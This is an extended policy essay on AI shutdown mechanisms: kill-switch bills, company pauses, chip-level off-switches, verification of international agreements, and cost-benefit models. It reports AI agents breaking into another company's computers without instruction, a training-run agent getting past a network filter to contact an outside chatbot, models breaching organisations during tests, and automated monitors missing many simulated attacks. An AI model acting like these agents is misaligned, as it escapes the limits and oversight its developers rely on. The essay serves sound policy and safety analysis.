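He dismissed the danger from AI systems acting alone, saying that the discussion showed how nontechnical various people are and that the systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". He is right that they can be shut down, since OpenAI could still stop its agents in July. But those agents had by then broken into another company's computers without anyone telling them to, so his claim that AI systems do not yet grab computers autonomously was out of date when he made it.

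Supporters of a switch can reply that monitoring only helps if somebody can act on what it finds. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to suspend a single account, which they would need against the criminal Gates has in mind, but it would not require them to look for that criminal. Requiring both monitoring and the ability to suspend accounts would work better than requiring either alone, and Gates's argument does not rule that out.

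Monitoring also works less well than Gates's remarks suggest. For a report on the risks of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time, according to Axios. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company, which has since fixed some of them. Anthropic designed the simulated attacks for the test, so the monitoring may do better against ordinary misuse, but the people Gates fears most would presumably try to hide what they were doing.

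His proposal would reduce privacy, a drawback he did not dwell on. A record of what everyone does with a model would include people's medical questions and business plans, and he wants law enforcement to help decide how the monitoring works. People who oppose a kill switch because they distrust the government may like this even less. The proposal would also do little about open-weight models, because a criminal running a copy at home would not keep such records.

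A bill closer to Gates's view is before Congress. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for tracking agents, checking who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. Revoking access is a kind of kill switch for one agent. Gates wants a legal duty, but Giella describes the bill as producing national standards and guidelines, so it may not oblige companies to do any of this.

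### The switch as a target

CyberScoop's op-ed calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor, a weakness that engineers deliberately build into a system and that attackers will try to find. As AI agents spread into banking, power and water, an attacker who got hold of one developer's switch could disrupt all three sectors at once. The writer thinks defenders will usually fail to protect the switch.

The op-ed's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while giving the government a guaranteed way to listen. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could evade this backdoor. The chip attached a field to each call that allowed officials to recover the key, and the receiving chip checked the field with a code only 16 bits long. A user could try random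 fields until one passed the check, and then make an encrypted call that officials could not decode. The writer says that researchers found a flaw in 1994 that let unauthorised parties exploit the backdoor, but the flaw Blaze found did not let outsiders use it.

The Clipper Chip is a warning that a kill switch may pass inspection and still fail to stop the system, because the company cut corners or the model has found a way around it. This risk is a stronger reason to test switches than to go without them.

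The fear of attackers doesn't depend on the precedent, though. The op-ed concedes that a backdoor in encryption exposes secrets, whereas a kill switch threatens only the system's availability. Supporters can add that an outage is reversible, because a company can turn a model back on but can't make a stolen message secret again. They can also point out that an attacker who triggers the switch doesn't gain control of the model.

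Supporters can also point out that much of the risk already exists. A company that runs a model on its own servers can turn them off, and criminals can already try to steal the passwords of the staff who do so. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says most AI laboratories have various ways to shut their systems down, according to Antena 3. H.R. 9917 would not give officials a login of their own, so it is misleading to call its requirement a "backdoor".

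A mandate would still add some risk. To carry out an order quickly, a company may want one command that stops everything, which would be a more attractive target for thieves than a hundred separate passwords. Companies that follow the same federal guidance could all have the same flaw. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would make theft harder, but it would also slow the response in an emergency, when one of them may be asleep. The right compromise depends on what is at stake. A developer could let one engineer suspend an agent under test and require several people to approve a shutdown that affects hospitals.

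This problem is more serious for switches inside chips, because the command would have to reach hardware that other people own. Researchers who proposed remotely enforced chip licences in 2024 warned that criminals might exploit them, according to Slashdot, a technology news site.

### Governments that misuse the power

A government with a lawful way to turn off a communication service may use it against its critics. Thierer likewise argues that a mandated kill switch over any information technology is extraordinarily dangerous if somebody abuses it. Reason adds that similar fears helped defeat a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch".

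The best-known American example is from San Francisco. On 11 August 2011 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), the region's train operator, expected a protest on its platforms over a fatal shooting by one of its police officers. To stop protesters from coordinating, it cut power for about three hours to the equipment that carried mobile-phone signals in several downtown stations. No protest took place, but passengers in those stations could not call anyone, including the emergency services.

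BART said it acted to prevent dangerous crowding on the platforms. The danger of misuse lies in cases like this, where officials have a real safety concern and also an interest in silencing the people who are causing it. BART could act at once because it controlled the equipment and needed no judge's approval. Later that year it adopted a policy that allowed such shutdowns only in extraordinary circumstances. In 2013 California went further with a law that generally requires officials to get a court order before interrupting a communication service, with an exception for extreme emergencies.

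Governments that can shut down the internet seldom reserve that power for rare emergencies once officials find it useful. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024 in its report *Emboldened offenders, endangered communities* (2025), the most it had recorded in a year up to then. Myanmar had 85 and India 84. Conflicts were the most common trigger. Protests were also a frequent one, and some governments cut the internet to stop students cheating in exams. Not all the shutdowns were national, and parties to armed conflicts imposed some of them.

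Turning off an AI model restricts people less than turning off the internet, because people who lose one model can still talk to each other and can often use another. The difference will shrink if people come to rely on a few models to find information and to write. A government could then punish a company whose model gives answers it dislikes by shutting the model down, without censoring any particular answer.

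The Trump administration's dealings with Anthropic show why critics take this seriously. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that earlier in 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist the company under a procurement law that officials had previously used against foreign adversaries, and that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that the court struck down the blacklisting. When the Commerce Department ordered the shutdown in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

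Whether the June order was itself a misuse is disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had got past the safeguards on one of the models in a way that could help someone make a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models also had. Rozenshtein, who sets out both accounts, adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. If Anthropic's account is right, it is hard to explain on safety grounds why the government restricted only some of these models.

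The order's legal basis was also odd. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, but applied its order to foreign nationals in general. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which opposes the order, notes that ten days earlier the White House had chosen voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The government lifted the ban after several weeks. By then, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, the order had hurt people who used the models to defend against cyberattacks and angered Europeans, while Chinese competitors gained ground.

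Supporters of H.R. 9917 can reply that all this happened without their bill, so rejecting it does not protect anyone from an arbitrary shutdown. A law that defines an emergency and sends disputes to a court gives a company more grounds to contest a shutdown than a letter under export law does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote days before the order that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found too dangerous, if there were safeguards against political favouritism.

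That reply is incomplete because H.R. 9917 would add a new power without limiting export controls. To answer the civil-liberties objection properly, Congress would have to limit those controls too, or at least require a judge's approval soon after any shutdown. California's law on communication services shows that a legislature can require a judge's approval and still leave room for emergencies. Requiring approval within a day or two after a shutdown would not delay the first response, and it would make it much harder to keep a model off for political reasons.

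### Leaving shutdown to the companies

If the government should not hold the power, the obvious alternative is to let companies decide when to stop their own systems. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both did so:

- In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that it paused some of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for successful actions) on its latest models for two weeks in August. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.
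- Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.
- On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said that it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with inference in which they use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. It promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

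These pauses suggest that companies will sometimes stop work that might make money, even when no law requires it. Both companies had strong competitors, so a delay of weeks mattered. They also knew far more than any official about which training runs were risky, so they could pause those and leave the rest running, which the Commerce Department did not manage to do in June.

But the pauses mostly delayed future products. As far as the companies' statements show, neither company took a model away from paying customers. OpenAI's September pause might have affected some, since it included inference, though press reports described it as a pause in training. So these months give little evidence of whether a company would turn off a model that was earning money, which is the decision that supporters of a law worry about most. The June case is closer. Anthropic withdrew its models from everyone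 only after a government order, and by Sacks's account it had already refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On Anthropic's account the refusal was reasonable because the danger was small. Either way, Anthropic was judging how serious the danger was while being asked to give up revenue.

The companies also stopped late. OpenAI's August pause came a month after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's breaches dated back to April. According to Alex Goryachev (2026), who writes about technology on his own site, OpenAI wants to shorten the delay and eventually make its internal shutdown process fully automatic. A shutdown that no manager had to approve would remove the temptation to wait, but it would probably also cause more false alarms, and the company could still turn off the automatic system.

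A company can also withdraw a promise to stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

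There is a respectable argument for Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge. If a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, the careless one may get ahead, and the world may be no safer. But this is also the best argument for a law, which could make both stop. Anthropic did pause some of its work six months after dropping the pledge, so a written policy is a poor guide to whether a company will stop or carry on.

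Joint promises have the same weakness. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is mainly a promise not to build or release a model, although some newspapers called it a kill switch. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments include no penalty for breaking them. They did not prevent Anthropic from rewriting its policy in February.

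The White House Accord of September 2026 is no easier to enforce. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it opened the door to future regulation but consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force. Auditors could still find a faulty shutdown switch before anyone needs it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, says more powerful models are harder to oversee. If she is right, outsiders will find it harder and harder to tell whether a company is keeping its commitments.

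The system is no longer entirely voluntary for companies that sell in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market. An American developer could comply by cutting off its European customers while still running the same model everywhere else.

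## The case for switches in chips and agreements between countries

People who want switches in chips or agreements between countries see the same weakness in Article 93, every national law and every company's promise: the model can still run somewhere else, either on the developer's own machines abroad or from a published or stolen copy.

Supporters of chip switches and international agreements also worry about rivals. A national law can't stop a company abroad, and a government may leave a dangerous model running if it expects its rival to carry on and fears falling behind.

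The worry about copies applies less to the strongest models, because most of their developers keep the weights secret. A switch in one country can stop such a model worldwide, as the June order to Anthropic did. This works only while the strongest models come from that country and nobody else has the weights.

### Stopping a system that has spread

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list what governments would need in an emergency. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in California. Their list has four parts:

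- Finding the system: investigators trace it, for instance by its internet address, to the machines it runs on.
- Slowing its spread: cloud companies, financial services and online job sites check that each customer is a real person, so that an AI system can't rent servers or earn money.
- Shutting down the machines: this is fairly simple if the system is confined to data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, the ideas they offer for research include shutting down parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and cyberweapons, and they don't know whether any of these would work.
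- Limiting the damage: stock markets, power grids and supply chains have circuit breakers, so that a failure in one part does not bring down the rest.

An emergency shutdown depends largely on finding the system. If officials know it is in three data centres, they can close those three. Otherwise, they must either close a great many or leave some copies running. Barnett and colleagues concede that tracing a rogue system could be effectively impossible.

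Michael Vermeer of RAND examined some of the last resorts in a 2025 study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, and expected them to do great harm to bystanders. Nuclear explosions high above the ground could disable electronics over a wide area, but they would also damage the power grids that hospitals and waterworks need. Shutting down the global internet would interrupt payments and communications everywhere. Software released to hunt the AI system could disrupt the computers it entered. The risk of such harm is a good reason to prepare narrower switches in advance.

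Countries also need to practice shutting down AI together. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes a full shutdown of all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. The campaign group compares this to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour. In a real emergency, a leader might have evidence that a model trained with a certain amount of computing power was dangerous. That leader would tell other leaders, and they would all shut down models trained with a similar amount.

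The drill would take ten minutes a year. It would show which companies can stop when asked and which officials can be reached. But companies that know the date can prepare for it, and the drill would not test whether anyone could find an escaped copy. A five-minute shutdown is also too short to show what breaks when a model stays off for a week.

### Checking that the other side has stopped

A country that agrees to stop will want to know whether the other side has stopped too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines ways to check, and assumes that the violator would be a government with plenty of money and skill.

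The simplest way to verify where chips are is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. A more technical method has each chip prove its location by answering messages from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 1,200 kilometres in four milliseconds. Because the signal has to travel both ways, a chip that answers within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres from the server. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, since anyone who extracts it can answer from somewhere else.

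A total shutdown is easier to verify than a partial one, though it also stops all the harmless work. In a partial shutdown, inspectors have to check what the running chips are doing, and Scher and Thiergart think that power consumption is a poor guide to this when a chip's owner is trying to hide it. If every chip in a building is supposed to be off, inspectors only need to know whether the building is drawing much power. Ansari (2026) assesses 20 hardware governance mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rates power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection.

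For agreements that restrict only training, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips. A group of, say, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, which requires little data to pass in or out, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips to train a large model. Limiting connections would not prevent people from using a dangerous model that has already been trained.

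Hidden chips are the main gap in verification. New training methods would let a country spread a forbidden training run over many distant sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small buildings. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips. They conclude that verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even soon, if governments have substantial political will. Most of the technical methods still need years of research, so an early agreement would depend on countries letting inspectors in.

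According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), improving the security of checks built into the AI chip can also mean delaying or redesigning the whole product, because the same chip does the AI work and checks it. Chipmakers have commercial reasons to resist that. The paper suggests separate hardware for verification, which specialists could secure without changing the AI chip.

### Petrie's off-switch

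A switch inside the chip could stop a machine that no inspector can reach. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block does a small but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works only if it has recently received permission. The chip is designed to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection.

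Permission works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the chip sends it to whoever authorises its use.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs that number with a secret key and returns the signature as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
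4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops working, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

Each licence fits only one nonce, so an old one can't be reused. The authoriser keeps the secret key, so a thief can't extract it from the chip. To run a stolen chip, the thief has to defeat thousands of separate blocks without damaging the useful work they do. Petrie's design reverses the attacker's usual advantage in computer security, which is needing to succeed only once.

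The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each would need 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million. That would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

The design is less suited to a fast emergency. The authoriser stops a chip by declining to renew its licence, so the chip keeps running until its allowance runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not switch off honest users' chips. A three-day licence issued at the start of July's attack on Hugging Face might have outlasted the attack. One-hour licences would stop chips sooner, but an hour-long fault at the authoriser would then stop every chip that relied on it. The switch would be too slow for ControlAI's five-minute drill, but it would work better against smuggled chips, where a delay of a few days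 matters little.

Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, but mentions national regulators and countries that have signed an agreement. The authoriser would have to guard the key extremely well, because a thief could issue unlimited licences, and somebody who destroyed every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently. Splitting the key among several parties makes theft harder, but the rule for combining the parts also determines who can stop the chips. If ten countries share control and all ten must approve each licence, any one of them can shut down everybody's chips by refusing. If six approvals are enough, stopping the chips takes five refusals, so a country facing an emergency would first have to persuade four others.

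### How close the switches are to working

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Requires R&D" means the mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has shown a clear way to build it.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Currently deployable |
| Cutting off a cloud customer | Currently deployable |
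| Software that checks a chip's location | Near-term |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Remotely disabling chips | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Training that needs several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

Barnett and colleagues reached a similar view a year earlier. They rated the readiness of data centre controls, including kill switches for the chips, as high and that of controls inside the chip as low. For the next few years, then, a government that wants to stop a large number of chips will have to act through data centre operators.

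Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough. The estimate leaves out the space needed for defences against attackers who disturb the voltage, or who measure a circuit's power use to work out its secrets. Measuring power use is less of a threat to Petrie's main design, which stores no secrets on the chip, but a well-timed voltage disturbance might still make a block accept a false licence. Even if each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up only about 5% of an H100, which would be a real but not prohibitive cost to a chipmaker.

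How secure the switch must be depends on who is attacking it. Ansari thinks companies that want to avoid a licence fee would mostly look for software flaws, which existing methods can largely prevent. A government laboratory could cut into a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be prohibitively expensive. A government would do better to tamper with the design or the factory so that every chip had a hidden way around the switch. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for chips that show evidence of tampering when inspected, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting violations. However, this evidence wouldn't help in an emergency that happened before the next inspection.

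The political rating is low because of concerns about sovereignty. Remote disablement would give the few countries that produce advanced chips power over everyone who buys them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of chip switches often cite as a model, inspects nuclear facilities with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Chip switches would require governments to accept much more outside control than the agency does.

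### The chips that are already installed

Even a perfect switch would work only on new chips. Suppose that from some date every new AI chip has one, nobody retires an old chip, and the world's installed computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *n* years, the share of computing power without a switch is 1/*g*ⁿ.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so *g* is about 3. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the stock in January at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit that counts every chip by how many H100s would match its performance. If the change had happened then, and growth continued at the same rate, the figures would be:

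| Years after the change | Installed capacity (millions) | Without a switch (millions) | Share without a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| 1 | 45 | 15 | 33% |
| 2 | 135 | 15 | 11% |
| 3 | 405 | 15 | 4% |

The share without a switch falls quickly, but the amount stays at fifteen million, which is 1,500 times the 10,000 chips whose unauthorised use Petrie's design aims to prevent. The real figure would eventually drop as old chips wear out, but in the meantime better methods will probably let people do more with the same chips.

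Growth may be slower than this. Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued, total computing power would eventually grow at about the same rate, and chips without a switch would still provide 6% of it after three years.

Starting design work early matters more than replacing chips quickly afterwards. A 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, which Ansari cites, estimated that leading chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year from January 2026, the capacity without a switch would reach about 59 million H100 equivalents after 18 months and about 590 million after four years.

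Countries that refuse to take part would also leave a growing amount of computing capacity outside the system. If some factories would not build in the switch and 5% of new capacity lacked one as a result, the unswitched amount in the table would rise to about 34 million by the third year, or 8.5% of the total.

Some existing chips may also be able to support licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, argues that a change to firmware, the basic software stored on a chip, could add it within a year to chips with certain common security features. The H100 appears to have these features. But somebody has to install the update, and an owner who expects to lose control of the chip has good reason not to. Firmware is also easier to attack than thousands of separate blocks. Firmware licensing would work best in large data centres whose owners obey the law.

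### When a country would stop

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each run a dangerous model and must decide whether to stop it. If both stop, each scores 0. A country that continues gains 3 if its rival stops, because it takes the lead, but only 1 if its rival also continues. A country that stops alone loses 4 because it falls behind. Each model left running also damages both countries.

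If each running model costs each country 2 in expected damage, the scores are as follows, with A's first:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −6, 1 |
| **A continues** | 1, −6 | −3, −3 |

A does better by continuing whatever B does, scoring 1 instead of 0 if B stops and −3 instead of −6 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and score −3, although both would have preferred to stop together and score 0. A promise to stop doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it. An agreement would need a penalty larger than 1 for continuing alone, or chips that won't run without the other side's permission.

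Now suppose that the expected damage from each running model is 4:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −8, −1 |
| **A continues** | −1, −8 | −7, −7 |

A prefers to stop if B stops, because 0 is better than −1, and to continue if B continues. Each side would stop if it trusted the other to do so, and with these numbers A should stop if it thinks the chance that B will stop is above one half. In this case inspectors could get both sides to stop without any power to punish, because they only have to convince each side that the other has stopped.

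The tables differ only in how much damage the countries expect. If the expected damage rises above 5, each country will stop even if the other continues. Evidence that models are dangerous may therefore help an agreement as much as better verification would.

How far a company falls behind also depends on how long it stops. A loss of 4 might be realistic for a halt of several years, but a company that turns off one model for a few days would fall behind much less. If the loss from stopping alone were only 1, then in the second table A would score −5 by stopping alone and −7 by continuing, so it would stop whatever B did. The fear that rivals will gain is therefore a strong argument for an agreement before a long halt to AI development, but a weak reason to delay an emergency stop.

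### Nvidia and the H20

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected kill switches in an August 2025 blog post entitled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips did not have them and should not, and that building them in would be a gift to hackers.

Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor. Nvidia had designed the H20 for sale in China under American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor, and the regulator published no evidence of one.

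China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the complaint may have been partly a pretext. Still, a proposal in Congress was enough to cast suspicion on a chip that had no known switch. A chip that the US government could turn off would be much harder to sell in China, and other governments might object too.

The Townhall opinion article *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) makes the commercial argument by comparing chip restrictions to a 1998 law that put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. The writer, who voted for the law as a congressman, fears that chip restrictions will have the same result, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

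Huawei's growth is poor evidence about the effect of switches, because no American chip had to have one. Export limits had already kept the best American chips out of China, which gave buyers enough reason to look elsewhere. The satellite case is more relevant. If customers leave for chips without switches, the share of the world's computing capacity without switches grows, which defeats the purpose of the requirement. The requirement would work better if every major chip-producing country adopted it at once.

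### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, would be the closest thing in American law to a chip-level requirement, but it does not require a kill switch. A committee version from March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The mechanism could be software, hardware or just periodic audits of the customer's site. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can return the chips before they arrive.

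The bill would still help with shutdown, because officials can't close a data centre they don't know about. But it covers only exported chips, and recording where a chip is doesn't enable anyone to stop it.

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

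Competition with China, more than fear of rogue AI, has advanced this measure, which can also serve as a foundation for shutdown. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The scandal gave new momentum to members of both parties who wanted tighter controls. The aim of competing with China helps the measure through Congress, but it won't make China any more willing to accept American mechanisms in its chips.

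Nvidia stopped resisting tracking in the same weeks. An industry group that it belongs to had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. MIT Technology Review then reported, according to Newsroom America, that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman behind the bill, that tracking was technically doable. On 30 November, according to Eastland, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits. The technical objection to tracking was evidently weaker than the industry had made it sound. Nvidia may object to kill switches for longer, because a customer loses much more when a chip stops working than when it reports its location.

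### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI".

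Neither statement obliges anyone to stop a system. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. The channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate, and Washington would need to know that an American company had a system to shut down. A warning from the victim's government might also help the company find out sooner than OpenAI did in July.

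A phone line can also help, but only a little, in the situation of the second payoff table, where each side will stop if it trusts the other. Either government can falsely say that it has stopped, so the other would still want inspectors or some other proof.

At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary said the two leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but no written statement mentions this agreement.

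Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected. At the summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. If he expects so little damage from AI, his payoffs are closer to those in the first table than the second, and he would probably refuse to stop even if China did. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told reporters that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

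Two governments could make a smaller agreement, in which each names an office to take reports about AI systems running on its territory and promises to answer within a few hours. Neither would have to give up any chips or admit inspectors, and each would still decide whether to shut anything down.

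## What a shutdown mechanism costs to build, keep ready and use

An office that takes calls about runaway AI systems costs little, but a mechanism that can stop those systems costs more because engineers have to build it and staff have to keep it ready. Whenever someone uses it, people also lose a service they were relying on, whether the emergency is real or a false alarm.

A mechanism is worth having if the harm it can be expected to prevent in a year exceeds its yearly costs:

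*p* × *L* × *s* > *B* + *R* + *f* × *U*

On the left, *p* is the chance of an emergency in a given year, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *s* is the share of that loss a shutdown would prevent. On the right, *B* is the cost of building the mechanism, spread over the years it lasts, *R* is the yearly cost of keeping it ready, *f* is the number of uses a year, including false alarms, and *U* is the cost of each use. These terms cover gains and losses to everybody, so a mechanism can pass the test and still be a bad deal for the company that has to build it.

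### Building it and keeping it ready

For a model that runs on its developer's own servers, *B* may be small. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June, although no law required it to have a kill switch.

Stopping one system without stopping everything around it takes more work. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* lists what financial firms would need, including an inventory of their AI systems, maps of what depends on them, a way to isolate one system from its neighbours, and procedures for ordering a stop and restoring service. Much of this belongs in *R*, since the inventory, for example, goes out of date whenever somebody installs a new agent.

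There seems to be no public estimate of *B* or *R* for a frontier developer. A-Team Insight gives no prices. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider whether compliance costs might "unduly burden" small businesses, but the U.S. House text gives no figure either.

Keeping three posts staffed day and night would cost roughly $7.5 million a year. A week has 168 hours, so each post takes about five people, or fifteen in all, at an assumed $500,000 per person per year. Drills need not add much to this. ControlAI proposes ten minutes of shutdown, and a company with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in about $1.3 million in that time.

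Staying ready for a shutdown can hurt a company in ways that don't appear in its budget. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable 5's customers for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this policy hurts its relations with customers, some of whom presumably don't want their data kept.

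Customers may end up paying the largest part of *R*. A firm that uses a model for important work needs another way to do that work if the model disappears, and a way to stop its own agents. Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast, according to ITPro. Kiteworks has products to sell, so its survey may overstate the problem, but most firms probably still need to prepare. If 100,000 firms each spent $10,000 a year on this, the total would be $1 billion a year, far more than the developer's fifteen people cost.

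Firms also need fallback systems for ordinary failures, so only part of the cost of these systems should be attributed to the shutdown mechanism. *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (Oxford Economics, 2026), a survey of 2,000 executives, puts the cost of downtime to the world's 2,000 largest companies at $600 billion a year, an average of $300 million each. That figure relies on executives' estimates of their own losses rather than company accounts, and Splunk, which sells software for detecting such failures, was a partner in the research. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, large companies already have good reason to prepare for downtime.

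A shutdown mechanism that nobody tests may prove inadequate when it is needed, despite the money spent on it. *You Haven't Got Mail* (2026), an article by the law firm Bracewell, reports that when Microsoft's email service failed in November, the partitions meant to contain a failure did not hold, and the usual tools for undoing a change could not remove a defect that had been in place since July. Microsoft had paid for these protections but found out only during the emergency that they were inadequate.

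### What outages suggest about the cost of using it

Accidental outages are the best evidence on *U*, because they show what people lose when a widely used service stops. Estimates of these losses vary widely, mostly because they include different things.

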